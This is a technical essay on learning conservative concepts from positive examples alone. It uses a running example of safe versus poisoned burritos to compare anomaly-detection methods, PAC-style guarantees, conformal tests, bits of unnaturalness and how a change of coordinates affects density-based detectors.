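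Negative examples can even widen a concept. In *How do people learn from negative evidence?*, Voorspoels, Navarro and colleagues (2015) told people, for example, that Mozart's music elicits alpha waves in the brain, then asked how likely it was that Nirvana's music does too. Across several topics, the average estimate for such cases was 35%. It rose to 54% when people also learned of a more distant negative example, such as that the sound of a falling rock does not elicit alpha waves. They apparently assumed that the negative example was chosen to show where the property stops, since a helpful informant would have mentioned rock music if only classical music had the property. In a later experiment with 200 people, the effect disappeared when the negative fact seemed to come from a card picked at random.

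This is a hazard for anyone teaching a conservative concept to a system that reasons as these people did. If a designer shows it a single burrito containing botulinum as a negative example, it may become more likely to accept one containing ricin, because it could infer that the designer would have mentioned ricin if ricin mattered. Treating negatives as weakly sampled is safer, because they then rule out only the hypotheses they contradict.

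### Mistakes among the examples

So far, every training example has been a true instance, but in practice some fraction ε may be mistakes or planted by an attacker. *IMPACT* (2026), a paper on anomalies in time series, contaminates training sets with 2% to 10% anomalies and describes how detectors that treat the unlabelled data as normal learn to accept new anomalies that resemble the contaminants. This is the worse kind of error for a conservative concept, since one poisoned burrito among the positives makes the detector more likely to accept others like it.

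Support vector methods can limit the effect of contaminants through ν, and minimum volume sets can do so through 1 − α, the share they may leave out. Setting either value requires a guess at the contamination rate ε, which *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination* (2026) treats as unknown from the start. Some contaminants have to be kept if the guess is too low, while true instances are also excluded if it is too high.

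Even the right guess for ε can fail on a small sample. Suppose we add a mistaken seventh example at 9 to the original six points, so that ε is 1/7, or 0.14. A one-class support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel of width 0.5 and ν = 1/7 accepts all seven examples, including 9. It drops 9 only when ν exceeds about 0.52, because ν sets only the maximum share of examples it can leave out. The minimum volume rule correctly excludes 9 here, since the smallest union of two intervals that holds six of the seven examples is 1.0 to 1.4 and 4.0 to 4.4.

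But the minimum volume rule relies on mistakes being scattered more thinly than true instances. If three of the nine examples are false readings of 9 from a faulty sensor, the smallest union of two intervals that holds six examples consists of the point 9 and one of the real clusters. Its length is 0.4, half that of the correct answer, so the rule discards three true instances and keeps the three errors.

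Recent experiments confirm that contamination generally makes detection worse. *SetAD* (2025) raised the share of hidden anomalies in the training data from 2% to 20%, and all the methods it compared got worse, though its own method declined more slowly. In *TACTIC for Navigating the Unknown* (2026), contamination noticeably hurt most methods, especially those that estimate densities. The paper's own model takes the training examples as input instead of being refitted to each data set. It stayed ahead of its competitors when its earlier training had included contaminated sets, though its scores also fell.

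Other researchers try to remove the mistakes. *IMPACT* estimates how much each training example influences the model, relabels suspicious ones as anomalies, and learns from them. On some data sets, its accuracy rose as the contamination rate increased. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) cleans the data before any detector is trained on it. It trains an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its inputs, and measures how closely each reproduction matches its original during the earliest rounds of training.

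The paper promises a "guaranteed high-integrity, clean dataset", but any cleaning method depends on an assumption about what mistakes look like. In the lopsided example above, the three lower values could be recordings from a rarely used speed or recordings of a broken pump, and the 93 numbers would be the same either way. Setting ν to 0.1 removes those three, which is right only if they are mistakes. A method must keep rare examples to tolerate uneven sampling but discount them to resist contamination, so choosing a method requires knowledge from outside the data.

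Clean data from elsewhere is one source of such knowledge. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) contaminates the training data of eleven detectors but sets their thresholds on clean validation data. With only a handful of burritos, someone can check each one by hand and then allow no slack, which also keeps the rare kinds in the concept.

### Points picked because they score well

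Guarantees about new instances also depend on how those instances arise. The error bound for the one-class support vector machine limits the chance of rejecting a new positive instance drawn at random from the same distribution as the training examples. Scott and Nowak's guarantee concerns the probability of a region under that distribution, and the conformal guarantees in the next section also require the new instance to be like the old ones. These guarantees don't cover an object that a system made because the object scored well.

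In the six-point example, the plain sphere gives its highest score to the point 2.7, in the middle of the gap. If no true instances fall in the gap, accepting points there doesn't change the false rejection rate, and no number of further positive examples will reveal the mistake. But a system that produces whatever scores highest will produce 2.7 every time.

A low rate of false acceptance does not solve this either. Suppose a system chooses among the burritos it can make that its classifier accepts, and one in a million of these is poisonous. If the system picks one at random, the risk is one in a million. If it generates ten million at random and makes the cheapest, there is a 99.995% chance that the candidates include a poisonous one. The risk is still one in a million if the poison is unrelated to the price. But if leaving out a safety step makes a burrito both cheaper and poisonous,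 the system will almost certainly choose a poisonous one. In general, choosing among *N* random candidates can multiply the risk by up to *N*.

Siddiqui and colleagues' guarantee avoids this difficulty because it covers every point at once, but it doesn't help if the cheap burrito fits no rare pattern.

Arbital suggests two defences. The system could refer doubtful cases to its users before acting, which works only as well as the users' checking. Alternatively, the definition of a conservative concept could exclude objects that the search has singled out. If only one of the accepted burritos has a special property that the system is looking for, that would be a reason to reject it. Arbital doubts that such an exclusion is easy to define, because anything the system plans to make is already special in that the system planned it.

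## What positive examples alone can guarantee about false acceptance

Positive examples carry no information about the rate of false acceptance, as stated without proof in the first section. The proof compares two worlds. In the first, the concept is every number from 1.0 to 4.4, but instances occur only between 1.0 and 1.4 and between 4.0 and 4.4. In the second, the concept is just those two intervals, and instances fall in them with the same probabilities as in the first.

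Any set of positive examples is equally likely in both worlds, so a learner trained only on positive examples behaves the same way in both. If it accepts 2.7, it is right in the first world but wrong in the second. If 2.7 is the only non-instance it is ever given in the second world, its false acceptance rate is 100%. A larger sample does not help, because even an infinite one would reveal only the distribution of positives, which is the same in both worlds.

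If instances have a density, a learner trained only on positives must reject nearly all new instances to guarantee a false acceptance rate below 1. Suppose it reports an upper limit on that rate that is correct with probability 1 − δ in every world. Take any point *x* that has zero probability under the distribution of positives. In some world *x* is the only non-instance that occurs, so accepting *x* there makes the rate 1. The learner can therefore accept *x* and report a limit below 1 with a probability of at most δ. Because the learner sees only positives, the same is true in every world with the same distribution of positives. When instances have a density, every single point has zero probability, even one in the middle of a cluster. With δ = 5%, a learner that always reports a limit below 1 must therefore reject at least 95% of new instances on average.

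So a useful limit on false acceptance has to come from an assumption, either about the concept or about the non-instances.

### Assuming that the concept follows a permitted rule

In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) restricted the rules that the concept may follow. His learner must produce a rule that never accepts a non-instance and, with high probability, rejects only a small share of true instances. He called this *one-sided error learning*. He noted that allowing both kinds of error would require a probability distribution over the non-instances, which his definition does not need.

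The closure from the first section (the points that every rule fitting the examples accepts) contains only true instances, provided that the concept follows a permitted rule. This guarantee does not involve probability and covers every point at once. The rare-pattern guarantee for anomaly detectors also covers every point at once, but it concerns rarity instead of membership. A system could search the closure for the cheapest or strangest object and still find only true instances.

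The remaining error is false rejection, and the simplest case is a class of rules that is *closed under intersection*, meaning that the overlap of any two permitted rules is also a permitted rule. If such a class is finite, the closure is the smallest permitted rule that fits the examples. The same holds for boxes with sides parallel to the axes. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) lists these boxes and the subspaces of a linear space among the standard examples of classes closed under intersection.

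Suppose the concept is a box in *d* dimensions, and the learner draws the smallest box around *n* independent examples. Its box lies inside the true one, so it can go wrong only by leaving out a margin. Tel Aviv University's *Introduction*, a set of lecture notes, bounds this margin in the plane with four strips, and the same argument works in any dimension:

1. Along each of the 2*d* faces of the true box, mark off a strip that holds a share ε/2*d* of the probability.
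2. If every strip contains an example, the learner's box reaches into all of them. Whatever it leaves out then lies within the strips, which hold at most ε in total.
3. A given strip contains no example with probability $(1-\varepsilon/2d)^n$, which is at most $e^{-n\varepsilon/2d}$.
4. The chance that at least one strip is empty is therefore at most $2d\,e^{-n\varepsilon/2d}$. This is no more than δ if

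$$n\ge\frac{2d}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}.$$

With ten features and ε = δ = 0.05, this comes to 400 × ln 400, or about 2,400 examples. With probability at least 95%, the resulting box rejects at most 5% of true instances, and it never accepts a non-instance. The number can be improved a little. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) proves that the closure achieves the best possible rate, up to a constant, for every class closed under intersection. That rate is $(V+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$, where *V* is the VC dimension (2*d* for boxes).

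A box also handles the botulinum problem better than an isolation forest does. If every training burrito has a botulinum reading of zero, the smallest box around the training data has no width in that direction, so it rejects any burrito with a higher reading.

Valiant's own example uses yes-or-no features, such as whether a burrito contains beans. The permitted rules are lists of conditions, each mentioning at most *k* features, such as "no ricin" or "beans or beef". The learner starts with every possible condition, so at first it rejects everything. It then deletes each condition that some positive example breaks. Positive examples never break the true rule's conditions, so the learner keeps all those conditions, and its rule is always at least as strict as the true one. With ten features, there are 20 possible conditions for *k* = 1 and 210 for *k* = 2. To get both error parameters down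 to 5%, Valiant's bound requires about 920 examples for *k* = 1 and 8,500 for *k* = 2.

If one cook made all the training burritos with cheddar, "contains cheddar" also remains a requirement. The learner then wrongly rejects burritos without cheddar until one is added to the training set.

### When the permitted rules are wrong, or too many

The guarantee depends on the choice of class. For the six-point example, the smallest single interval is 1.0 to 4.4, which includes 2.7. So 2.7 must be an instance if the concept is a single interval, but if the concept is the two short intervals, the supposedly certain acceptance of 2.7 is a mistake.

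Allowing unions of two intervals avoids that mistake but makes the classifier useless, because it then rejects every new point. Such a union can leave out any one of the five gaps between neighbouring examples, so no new point belongs to all the unions that fit. The closure still makes no false acceptances, but it contains only the six examples.

The same thing happens with half-planes, which are among the simplest rules in two dimensions, each consisting of everything on one side of a straight line. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) points out that the closure for half-planes, and for half-spaces generally, is the convex hull of the examples. In the plane, this is the shape a rubber band would make around them. If the instances lie on a circle, the hull touches the circle only at the examples, so it misses every new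 instance.

A learner that tolerates some false acceptance fails too. Suppose there are a million points on a circle. For each point *x*, some half-plane contains all the others and leaves *x* out. Ben-David and colleagues consider a world where *x* is a non-instance and makes up half of everything the classifier meets. A classifier that accepted *x* there would be wrong half the time, so a learner that is reliable 95% of the time must reject *x* at least 95% of the time. Now suppose that all the points are instances. A learner with 1,000 examples cannot tell this world from one where a point it hasn't seen is a non-instance. It will therefore reject each unseen point at least 95% of the time, and nearly all the points are unseen. More examples do not solve the problem in general, because a circle can hold any number of points.

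In *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025) describe the early theory as largely negative, because almost no interesting classes are learnable from positive examples alone.

### Asking about particular objects

Valiant's learner could also ask whether a chosen object is an instance. Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026), in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, show that such questions make half-spaces learnable with no false acceptances at all. In the plane, the method works like this:

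1. Draw the convex hull of the examples.
2. At each corner of the hull, extend the two edges that meet there and close them off with a third line, to make a triangle that contains the whole hull.
3. Ask about the triangle's three corners. If all three are instances, so is everything between them, because a half-plane contains every line segment that joins two of its points.
4. Accept the first triangle that passes.

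At least one triangle lies inside the true half-plane. If a line parallel to the true boundary moves towards the hull, it first touches the hull at a corner. The two edges that meet there lead away from the boundary, so they form a triangle inside the half-plane with a suitable third line. Triangles are simple enough that the number of examples needed to cover most instances does not depend on the hull's complexity.

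The questions concern objects at or beyond the edge of the examples, so someone must be able to judge unfamiliar objects reliably. Christiano relied on the same ability, and asking questions doesn't remove the need for it. Questions also don't make every class learnable. Half-spaces remain unlearnable when every feature must be 0 or 1, the learner can ask only about such points, and the number of examples and questions may grow only polynomially with the number of features.

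### Spreading the mistakes around

The closure is often not a permitted rule itself. When the rules are half-planes, for example, it is a convex hull. Natarajan showed in 1987 that a learner that must output a permitted rule and make no false acceptances can succeed only if the class is closed under intersection and has a finite VC dimension. He conjectured that tolerating a few false acceptances would not enlarge the set of learnable classes.

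Ben-David and colleagues disproved the conjecture. In their example, the permitted rules are {1}, {2} and every set {1, 2, *i*} with *i* of at least 3. After seeing many 1s and many 2s, the learner could safely answer {1, 2}, but that set is not a permitted rule, so it outputs {1, 2, *M*}, with *M* picked at random from *N* numbers, for some large *N*. This rule accepts any particular non-instance with probability at most 1/*N*, so the average rate of false acceptance is tiny. In general, a class is learnable in this way exactly when its VC dimension is finite and the learner can always spread its extra acceptances so that any particular non-instance has a small enough chance of being accepted.

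This is a bad trade-off for a system that searches for the most unusual thing its classifier accepts. The rule {1, 2, *M*} almost always accepts one non-instance, and such a system will find it. Natarajan's stricter requirement is closer to what a conservative concept needs.

Some classes are learnable only with a random choice of this kind. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* proves that, for one class of VC dimension 2, the existence of a learner without randomness can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics. This has no practical consequence for measured data, because the example needs a far larger infinity of possible objects than a computer could represent. On any countable set of objects, three conditions on the class determine whether such a learner exists.

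Allowing no false acceptances also helps when the things being classified respond to the classifier. *PAC Learning with Improvements* proves that a class that is closed under intersection and has finite VC dimension can still be learned when agents can change themselves to be accepted. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) extends this result by characterising exactly which classes are learnable.

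### Unlabelled examples

For most concepts, no class of rules can be trusted completely. Another remedy is *positive-unlabelled learning*, which combines the positive examples with an unlabelled random sample of everything the classifier will have to classify.

*Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2026) states a theorem that Bing Liu and colleagues proved in 2002. The theorem concerns a learner that considers the permitted rules that accept every positive example and picks the one that accepts the fewest unlabelled objects. With enough positive examples, all of these rules cover nearly all the true instances, so they differ mainly in how many non-instances they accept. The rule that accepts the fewest unlabelled objects is therefore the one that accepts the fewest non-instances. This method is the minimum volume rule with the number of unlabelled objects accepted in place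 of volume.

For a class with VC dimension *V*, it is enough for each sample to have a size of at least

$$M\,\frac{V\ln(1/\varepsilon)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

where *M* is a constant. Half-planes have a VC dimension of 3, so they become learnable. The theorem still assumes that the concept follows a permitted rule, and that the positive examples are a fair sample of the instances in the same stream as the unlabelled objects. If an engineer recorded the positives at only one pump speed, healthy recordings at other speeds would look like non-instances worth excluding.

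In a harder setting, *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2025) proves that the learner needs on the order of $V/\varepsilon^2$ examples of each kind, positive and unlabelled, no matter how many it has of the other.

The unlabelled sample does not have to come from exactly the right distribution. Lee and colleagues draw it from a reference distribution *D* instead of the distribution *D\** that the classifier will face. They require that for every set *S* of objects,

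$$D^*(S)\le\frac1\sigma\,D(S)^{1/q},$$

with known constants σ between 0 and 1 and *q* of at least 1. So a kind of object that hardly ever appears in the reference sample must also be rare in use. If half the reference sample comes from *D\** and half from somewhere irrelevant, the condition holds with σ = 1/2 and *q* = 1.

Every class with a finite VC dimension $V$ is then learnable from a sample of about $V/(\varepsilon\sigma)^{2q}$, ignoring logarithms and constants. For boxes in ten dimensions with ε = 0.05 and σ = 1/2, the sample size is about 32,000 for *q* = 1 and 51 million for *q* = 2. A burrito maker that invents new recipes may violate the condition altogether, since every batch it makes can include something absent from the reference sample.

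### Without a list of permitted rules

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, drop the assumption that the concept follows a permitted rule. Instances and non-instances may even overlap, so that the same measurements can come from either. They assume only that the unlabelled objects come from a mixture

$$(1-\pi)P+\pi Q,$$

where *P* is the distribution of instances, *Q* is the distribution of non-instances, and π is the share of non-instances. The positive examples must be a fair sample from *P*, and π must be above zero.

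If *P* and *Q* have densities *p* and *q*, the density of the mixture divided by that of the instances is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)p(x)+\pi q(x)}{p(x)}=(1-\pi)+\pi\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The right side increases with *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*), which is the ideal score for telling non-instances from instances. So a classifier that optimally separates positive examples from unlabelled ones also optimally separates instances from non-instances, even though it was trained without labelled non-instances. We can therefore fix a tolerable rate of false rejection and minimise the share of unlabelled objects accepted.

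Volume-based methods, by contrast, are optimal only if non-instances are spread uniformly over the region where instances occur, and Blanchard and colleagues warn that they can otherwise do arbitrarily badly. Their own method adapts to any distribution *Q* of non-instances. For a fixed class of classifiers with a finite VC dimension, they prove that the method's false acceptance rate approaches the best that the class can achieve at the chosen false rejection rate. The bound on the remaining gap is proportional to 1/π, where π is the proportion of non-instances in the unlabelled sample, so the bound is ten times looser at 1% than at 10%.

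But approaching the best rate is different from knowing what the rate is. Suppose a classifier rejects 5% of true instances and accepts 87% of the unlabelled objects. The accepted objects are a mixture of correct and false acceptances, so

$$0.87=0.95\,(1-\pi)+\pi\,Q(A).$$

The table solves this for different values of π.

| Share of non-instances, π | Implied rate of false acceptance |
|---|---|
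| 8.4% | 0% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 20% | 55% |
| 50% | 79% |
| 100% | 87% |

π must be at least about 8.4%, because a smaller value would make the false acceptance rate negative. Blanchard and colleagues use this reasoning to derive a lower confidence limit on π. They also prove that no useful upper limit can hold for all distributions, since non-instances can be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from instances. In this example, the classifier could be accepting none of the non-instances or 87% of them. Determining which requires an estimate of π from another source.

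If π is zero, the unlabelled sample contains only more positive examples, and the problem of the two worlds returns. To handle this case, Blanchard and colleagues suggest adding a small proportion of artificial points, scattered uniformly, to the unlabelled sample. Any real non-instances in the sample will outweigh the artificial points, but if there are none, the method falls back on minimising volume.

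### Conformal tests limit the other error

Conformal methods offer a guarantee about false rejection that holds for any distribution of instances. The guarantee does not cover false acceptance, so it is not a way around the two worlds.

Take any score that is lower for more unusual objects, and compute it for *n* positive examples that played no part in designing the score. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, gives the standard formula for comparing a new object with them:

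$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:s_i\le s_{\text{new}}\}}{n+1}.$$

Here $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are the scores of the examples, and the numerator counts the new object and every example that scores no higher than it. If two of 99 examples score no higher than the new object, *p* is 3/100, and a test that rejects whenever *p* is at most 0.05 rejects the object.

If the new object is a true instance and the 100 objects are *exchangeable* (their joint distribution does not depend on their order), the new one is equally likely to have any rank from lowest to highest. Its chance of being among the lowest five is then 5%, or less if there are ties, whatever the distribution's other properties. This guarantee is exact for samples of any size, unlike the support vector bound, which is too loose to use.

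Even if the score were a random number, the test would still reject 5% of true instances, as guaranteed, but it would also accept 95% of non-instances. So the guarantee places no limit on false acceptance, which depends on the score and on what the non-instances are like.

Small samples make the test accept more. With five burritos, the smallest possible *p* is 1/6, so a test at the 5% level accepts every object. The test needs at least 19 examples to reject anything.

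The 5% is also an average over possible sets of examples. With 99 examples, about one set in twenty produces a classifier that rejects more than 9% of true instances. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives a method whose guarantee holds for the particular set of examples used. It also shows how to test many objects together while controlling the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of true instances among the objects rejected. Both results concern wrongly rejected objects, as the basic guarantee does.

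### Bits of unnaturalness

Taylor's proposal in *Learning a concept using only positive examples* limits the expected harm instead of drawing a boundary. Let *b* be the distribution of natural burritos, as learned from the examples, and let *F* be the set of burritos that the system is able to print. The system draws a burrito from *b*, restricted to *F*. To measure how strange the result may be, Taylor defines its *bits of unnaturalness* as

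$$u=-\log_2 b(F),$$

where *b*(*F*) is the chance that a natural burrito happens to be printable. If one in a thousand is, *u* is about 10.

The measure extends to any way of choosing burritos. If the system draws them from a distribution *g*, its unnaturalness is the largest value of $\log_2(g(x)/b(x))$ over all burritos *x*. The restricted distribution makes every printable burrito more probable by the same factor, 1/*b*(*F*), so the two definitions agree.

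Now let *c*(*x*) be the harm that burrito *x* would do, which can be anything from zero upwards. Since *g*(*x*) is never more than $2^u b(x)$,

$$E_g[c]=\sum_x g(x)\,c(x)\;\le\;2^u\sum_x b(x)\,c(x)=2^u\,E_b[c].$$

With 10 bits of unnaturalness, the expected harm is at most 1,024 times that of a natural burrito. If one natural burrito in a billion is poisonous, at most about one in a million of the system's burritos will be. The same formula covers the previous section's warning about choosing among *N* random candidates, because such a choice makes no burrito more than *N* times as probable. Choosing the cheapest of ten million burritos adds about 23 bits of unnaturalness.

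The bound assumes that natural burritos are very rarely harmful and that *b* describes them accurately, but it doesn't require examples of poison or a definition of harm. People who have eaten burritos for years have good evidence for the first assumption. The second is much harder to establish if *b* has to cover every arrangement of atoms.

Using the largest ratio instead of an average also matters. Suppose a system prints ordinary burritos 99% of the time and otherwise prints one particular poisoned burrito, whose natural probability is $2^{-100}$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio, is less than 1 bit, while the logarithm of the largest ratio is about 93 bits. A commenter on Taylor's post made the general point that the maximum "seems harder to hack".

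Taylor listed several problems with the idea:

- **Paralysis.** Any new way of making burritos will produce some that the old ways would hardly ever have produced. Most are harmless, but the measure counts them all as unnatural, so the system may be unable to make anything.
- **Butterfly effects.** A single natural burrito might change the course of history, for better or worse. If the expected harm is huge and only an equally huge expected benefit balances it, a limit on harm alone is little comfort. One bit is enough to exclude the half of burritos whose side effects are good.
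- **Repetition.** Bits add up. A hundred independent burritos with 1 bit each have 100 bits between them, and the bound on the whole batch becomes useless. A long enough series could even carry a message, since it would gradually reveal which burritos are in *F*.

For the last problem, Taylor suggested measuring how unnatural the process that produces the burritos is, so that a long series from one reasonably natural process would not count as very unnatural.

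### The radioactive burrito

In *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, Stuart Armstrong (2017) imagined a distant gamma-ray burst that raises the level of carbon-14 throughout the food chain. All the training burritos are slightly radioactive, so the system learns radioactivity as a feature of burritos. By the time it has to make one, the radiation has faded. Ordinary burritos no longer match the learned distribution, so making one counts as infinitely unnatural.

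The obvious response, giving the system more options, can lower the measured unnaturalness by allowing the kind of engineering the measure was supposed to discourage. Suppose some of the training burritos contained bits of tin foil, so the learned distribution allows for some metal. The system could then fill a burrito with tiny machines that filter out carbon-12 to restore the expected proportion of carbon-14. Such a burrito has a positive probability under the learned distribution, so adding it to the options lowers the measured unnaturalness. Armstrong worries more generally that powerful optimisation can reproduce accidental biases in the training examples that ordinary cooking cannot.

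Taylor asked whether such burritos wouldn't be very unnatural anyway, since natural ones contain no such machines. Armstrong agreed, but said that all normal burritos were ruled out and these were not. He added that he should perhaps have chosen a better example.

Adding options to *F* can only raise *b*(*F*), whether the options are harmless or terrible, so a fall in unnaturalness is no evidence that a larger set is safer. The bound on expected harm still holds. If the burritos with machines have a combined natural probability of $2^{-80}$, the larger set still has 80 bits of unnaturalness. A system with a fixed tolerance of 20 bits would not print from either set, but a system that simply chooses the set with fewer bits would print the burritos with machines.

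## How the choice of features and of volume decides what counts as novel

The radioactive burritos caused trouble because the system treated carbon-14 as one of the features that make a burrito normal. Every one-class method depends on someone's choice of what to measure and on what scale. Suppose the numbers in the six-point example are one engineer's record of the seconds a pump takes for each stroke. A second engineer records strokes per second, which is the reciprocal, so the two records contain the same information. Both engineers draw balls around their examples, using the smallest radius at which every example would still be accepted if it were left out.

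| Measured as | Radius | Accepted region, in seconds | Accepts 2.7? | Accepts 4.8? | Accepts 9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per stroke | 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.6 and 3.8 to 4.6 | no | no | no |
| Strokes per second | 0.167 | 0.86 to 1.83 and 2.4 to 16.5 | yes | yes | yes |

On the second scale, all slow strokes are close together. A stroke of 9 seconds is 0.116 away from one of 4.4 seconds, which is less than the distance between strokes of 1.0 and 1.2 seconds.

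Measuring strokes per second instead of seconds per stroke also changes volume. Suppose half of all strokes last between 1.0 and 1.4 seconds and half between 4.0 and 4.4, spread evenly within each range. In seconds, the two clusters have the same length and density, so either one is a smallest region holding half the probability. In strokes per second, the cluster of slow strokes is about one-thirteenth as long as the cluster of fast ones, so it is the only smallest region.

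### Making any density flat

Let *f* be a smooth, invertible change of scale. Where it spreads points apart the density falls, and where it squeezes them together the density rises:

$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x))=\frac{p(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

Now replace each point with its cumulative probability, $F(x)=P(X\le x)$, and assume that the density is above zero everywhere. The slope of *F* at *x* is *p*(*x*), so the new density is *p*(*x*)/*p*(*x*), or 1, at every point. On the new scale, a region *G* has length

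$$\int_G F'(x)\,dx=\int_G p(x)\,dx=P(G).$$

Every region that holds 95% of the probability therefore has a length of 0.95, so all of them are minimum volume sets.

In the six-point example, a kernel density with a bandwidth of 0.2 gave a 95% region of two short intervals around the clusters. Measured on the flattened scale, the whole line except for a strip about 0.07 wide around 1.2 is the same size as those two intervals. That region accepts 2.7, 4.8 and 9 but rejects 1.2, which is one of the six points. Replacing measurements with their percentile ranks, a common way to handle awkward data, flattens a single feature in almost the same way.

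Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, tested the effect of changing coordinates on detectors of the kind that particle physicists use. The background events came from a standard normal distribution in two features, and the anomalies were shifted by 1 in each. An autoencoder and a density model did reasonably well in the original coordinates. Both failed after flattening, and after a different change, tanh(*x* + 2), they systematically rejected the anomalies.

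Those changes were designed to do damage, but a second test used a change that a physicist might make without much thought. The density model received either the two masses from each simulated collision or their logarithms. Each version flagged the 1% of events it rated most anomalous, and the two selections shared only about 20% of their events.

### Any ranking at all

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, turn this into a general objection. They propose that, given unlimited data, a detector should classify an object the same way under any continuous and invertible change in how we describe it. Density methods fail this standard even when the density is known exactly, whereas an ideal two-class classifier meets it because enough labelled examples of both classes determine the boundary under any description.

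Their first result allows any ranking. Let *s* be any continuous score that stays above some positive number. Leave every feature alone except the last, and replace that one with

$$\int_0^{x_d}\frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_{d-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{d-1},t)}\,dt.$$

The new feature changes at the rate *p*/*s*, so the new density is *p* ÷ (*p*/*s*), which is *s*. If *s* is highest for poisoned burritos, the new density is highest for them too.

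The second result is that requiring a particular distribution does not prevent this when there are at least two features. Many neural networks impose such a requirement by learning to map their training data to a standard normal. Le Lan and Dinh transform the data so that its density is uniform, then rotate a small patch containing two chosen points. The rotation is half a turn at the points and decreases towards the edge of the patch. It preserves volume, so the density stays uniform. Undoing the first transformation restores the original distribution, but with the two points swapped. A network can therefore map the data to a perfect normal distribution and still put a strange object at its centre and an ordinary one far out.

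Typical sets also depend on the choice of scale, because on a scale that flattens the density, every point has the same log-density and counts as typical. The perfectly average screwdriver had the highest density when we listed its 100 features, but if we describe each screwdriver by its distance *r* from the centre and a set of angles, the density gains a factor of $r^{99}$. The density is then zero at the centre, where the average screwdriver is, and, for any fixed direction, highest at a distance of about 9.95.

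### Can we fix the volume instead?

The two engineers can avoid this inconsistency by transforming the reference measure along with the data, instead of measuring volume afresh in the new coordinates. Every region then keeps its size and every verdict stays the same. *Dynamical uncertainty geometry for nonlinear transport* (2026) takes this approach, defining density relative to a declared reference measure. It also warns that a different measure can reorder the densities and change how many pieces a region has, so the engineers must first agree on which measure to use.

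Le Lan and Dinh prefer to make that choice explicit by scoring each point with a ratio *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *q* is a guess at the distribution of non-instances. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that the entropy term that distorted plain density scores also cancels on average. Kasieczka and colleagues in effect estimated such a ratio by training a classifier to separate pure background from a mixture containing 10% of the events of interest. The classifier did equally well on every scale, but it needed the mixture for training. For detectors that have only the background, *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026) still lists dependence on coordinates as an inherent limitation.

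Sometimes a symmetry of the problem determines which measure to use, though there is no obvious symmetry that would do this for burritos. *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* (2026), a paper on statistical inference, recommends measuring the size of a confidence set with a measure that respects such symmetries. For a positive quantity with arbitrary units, the natural size of an interval from *a* to *b* is ln(*b*/*a*). The pump's two clusters then have sizes of 0.34 and 0.10, and both engineers get the same figures.

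Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that density gives the best possible ranking if non-instances are spread uniformly, as Tax assumes. They suspect that some change of coordinates always makes this assumption true, but finding that change would presumably require knowing where the novelties are.

Another approach is to score images by a quantity that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, use the gradient of the log-density with respect to the model's parameters, which measures how strongly training on a new image would change the model. Recoding an image adds a term to its log-density, but that term doesn't depend on the parameters, so the gradient stays the same. The term can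 be large. For 20 CIFAR-10 photographs, switching from red, green and blue to hue, saturation and value changed the log-density by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per colour value. By comparison, the average gap between CIFAR-10 and house numbers was 1.07 in the experiment that started the debate about typicality.

The gradient score beat the typicality test for most pairs of models and data sets. Dauncey and colleagues caution that a network's parameters often encode assumptions about which images are close together. Although their score doesn't depend on how we represent the image, it still depends on the network's design.

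The deepest disagreement is about points where instances never occur. A smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse leaves a density of zero at zero. If Zhang and colleagues are right that house numbers have zero density among CIFAR-10 images, no such change can make a house number look normal to a perfect model. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even the slightest normally distributed noise to the images makes the density positive everywhere. For a conservative concept, Zhang's assumption is attractive but gives little practical help. Both engineers would find the same gap between the pump's clusters if they had unlimited data, but with six examples they have to choose a margin, and that margin depends on the scale.

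### Which changes affect which detector

In practice, most coordinate changes are milder. The table assumes that there are several features and that we retrain the detector with the same settings after each change. The nearest-neighbour method sets its threshold by rank, and the minimum volume set is the ideal one, with ordinary volume measured in the new features.

| Detector | Shift | Rotation | Rescaling one feature | Monotone bend of one feature |
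|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Same: distances do not change | Same: distances do not change | Can change: the feature counts for more or less in every distance | Can change: some distances grow and others shrink |
| Gaussian-kernel boundary | Same: the kernel uses only distances | Same: the kernel uses only distances | Can change: the kernel's width covers a different span of the feature | Can change: the width covers different spans in different places |
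| Minimum volume set | Same: volumes do not change | Same: volumes do not change | Same: every volume grows or shrinks by the same factor | Can change: some volumes grow and others shrink |
| Isolation forest | Same: the cuts move with the data | Can change: the cuts stay parallel to the axes | Same: each cut is equally likely to fall in the same gap as before | Can change: wide gaps attract cuts, and the bend alters which gaps are wide |

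*Level Sets Based Distances for Probability Measures and Ensembles with Applications* (2015) proves a related result, that distances between distributions based on their level sets do not change under shifts, rotations and uniform rescaling. The entries for minimum volume sets do not necessarily hold for estimates of those sets. For example, the regions that Scott and Nowak build from grid cells change if the data are rotated and the grid is not.

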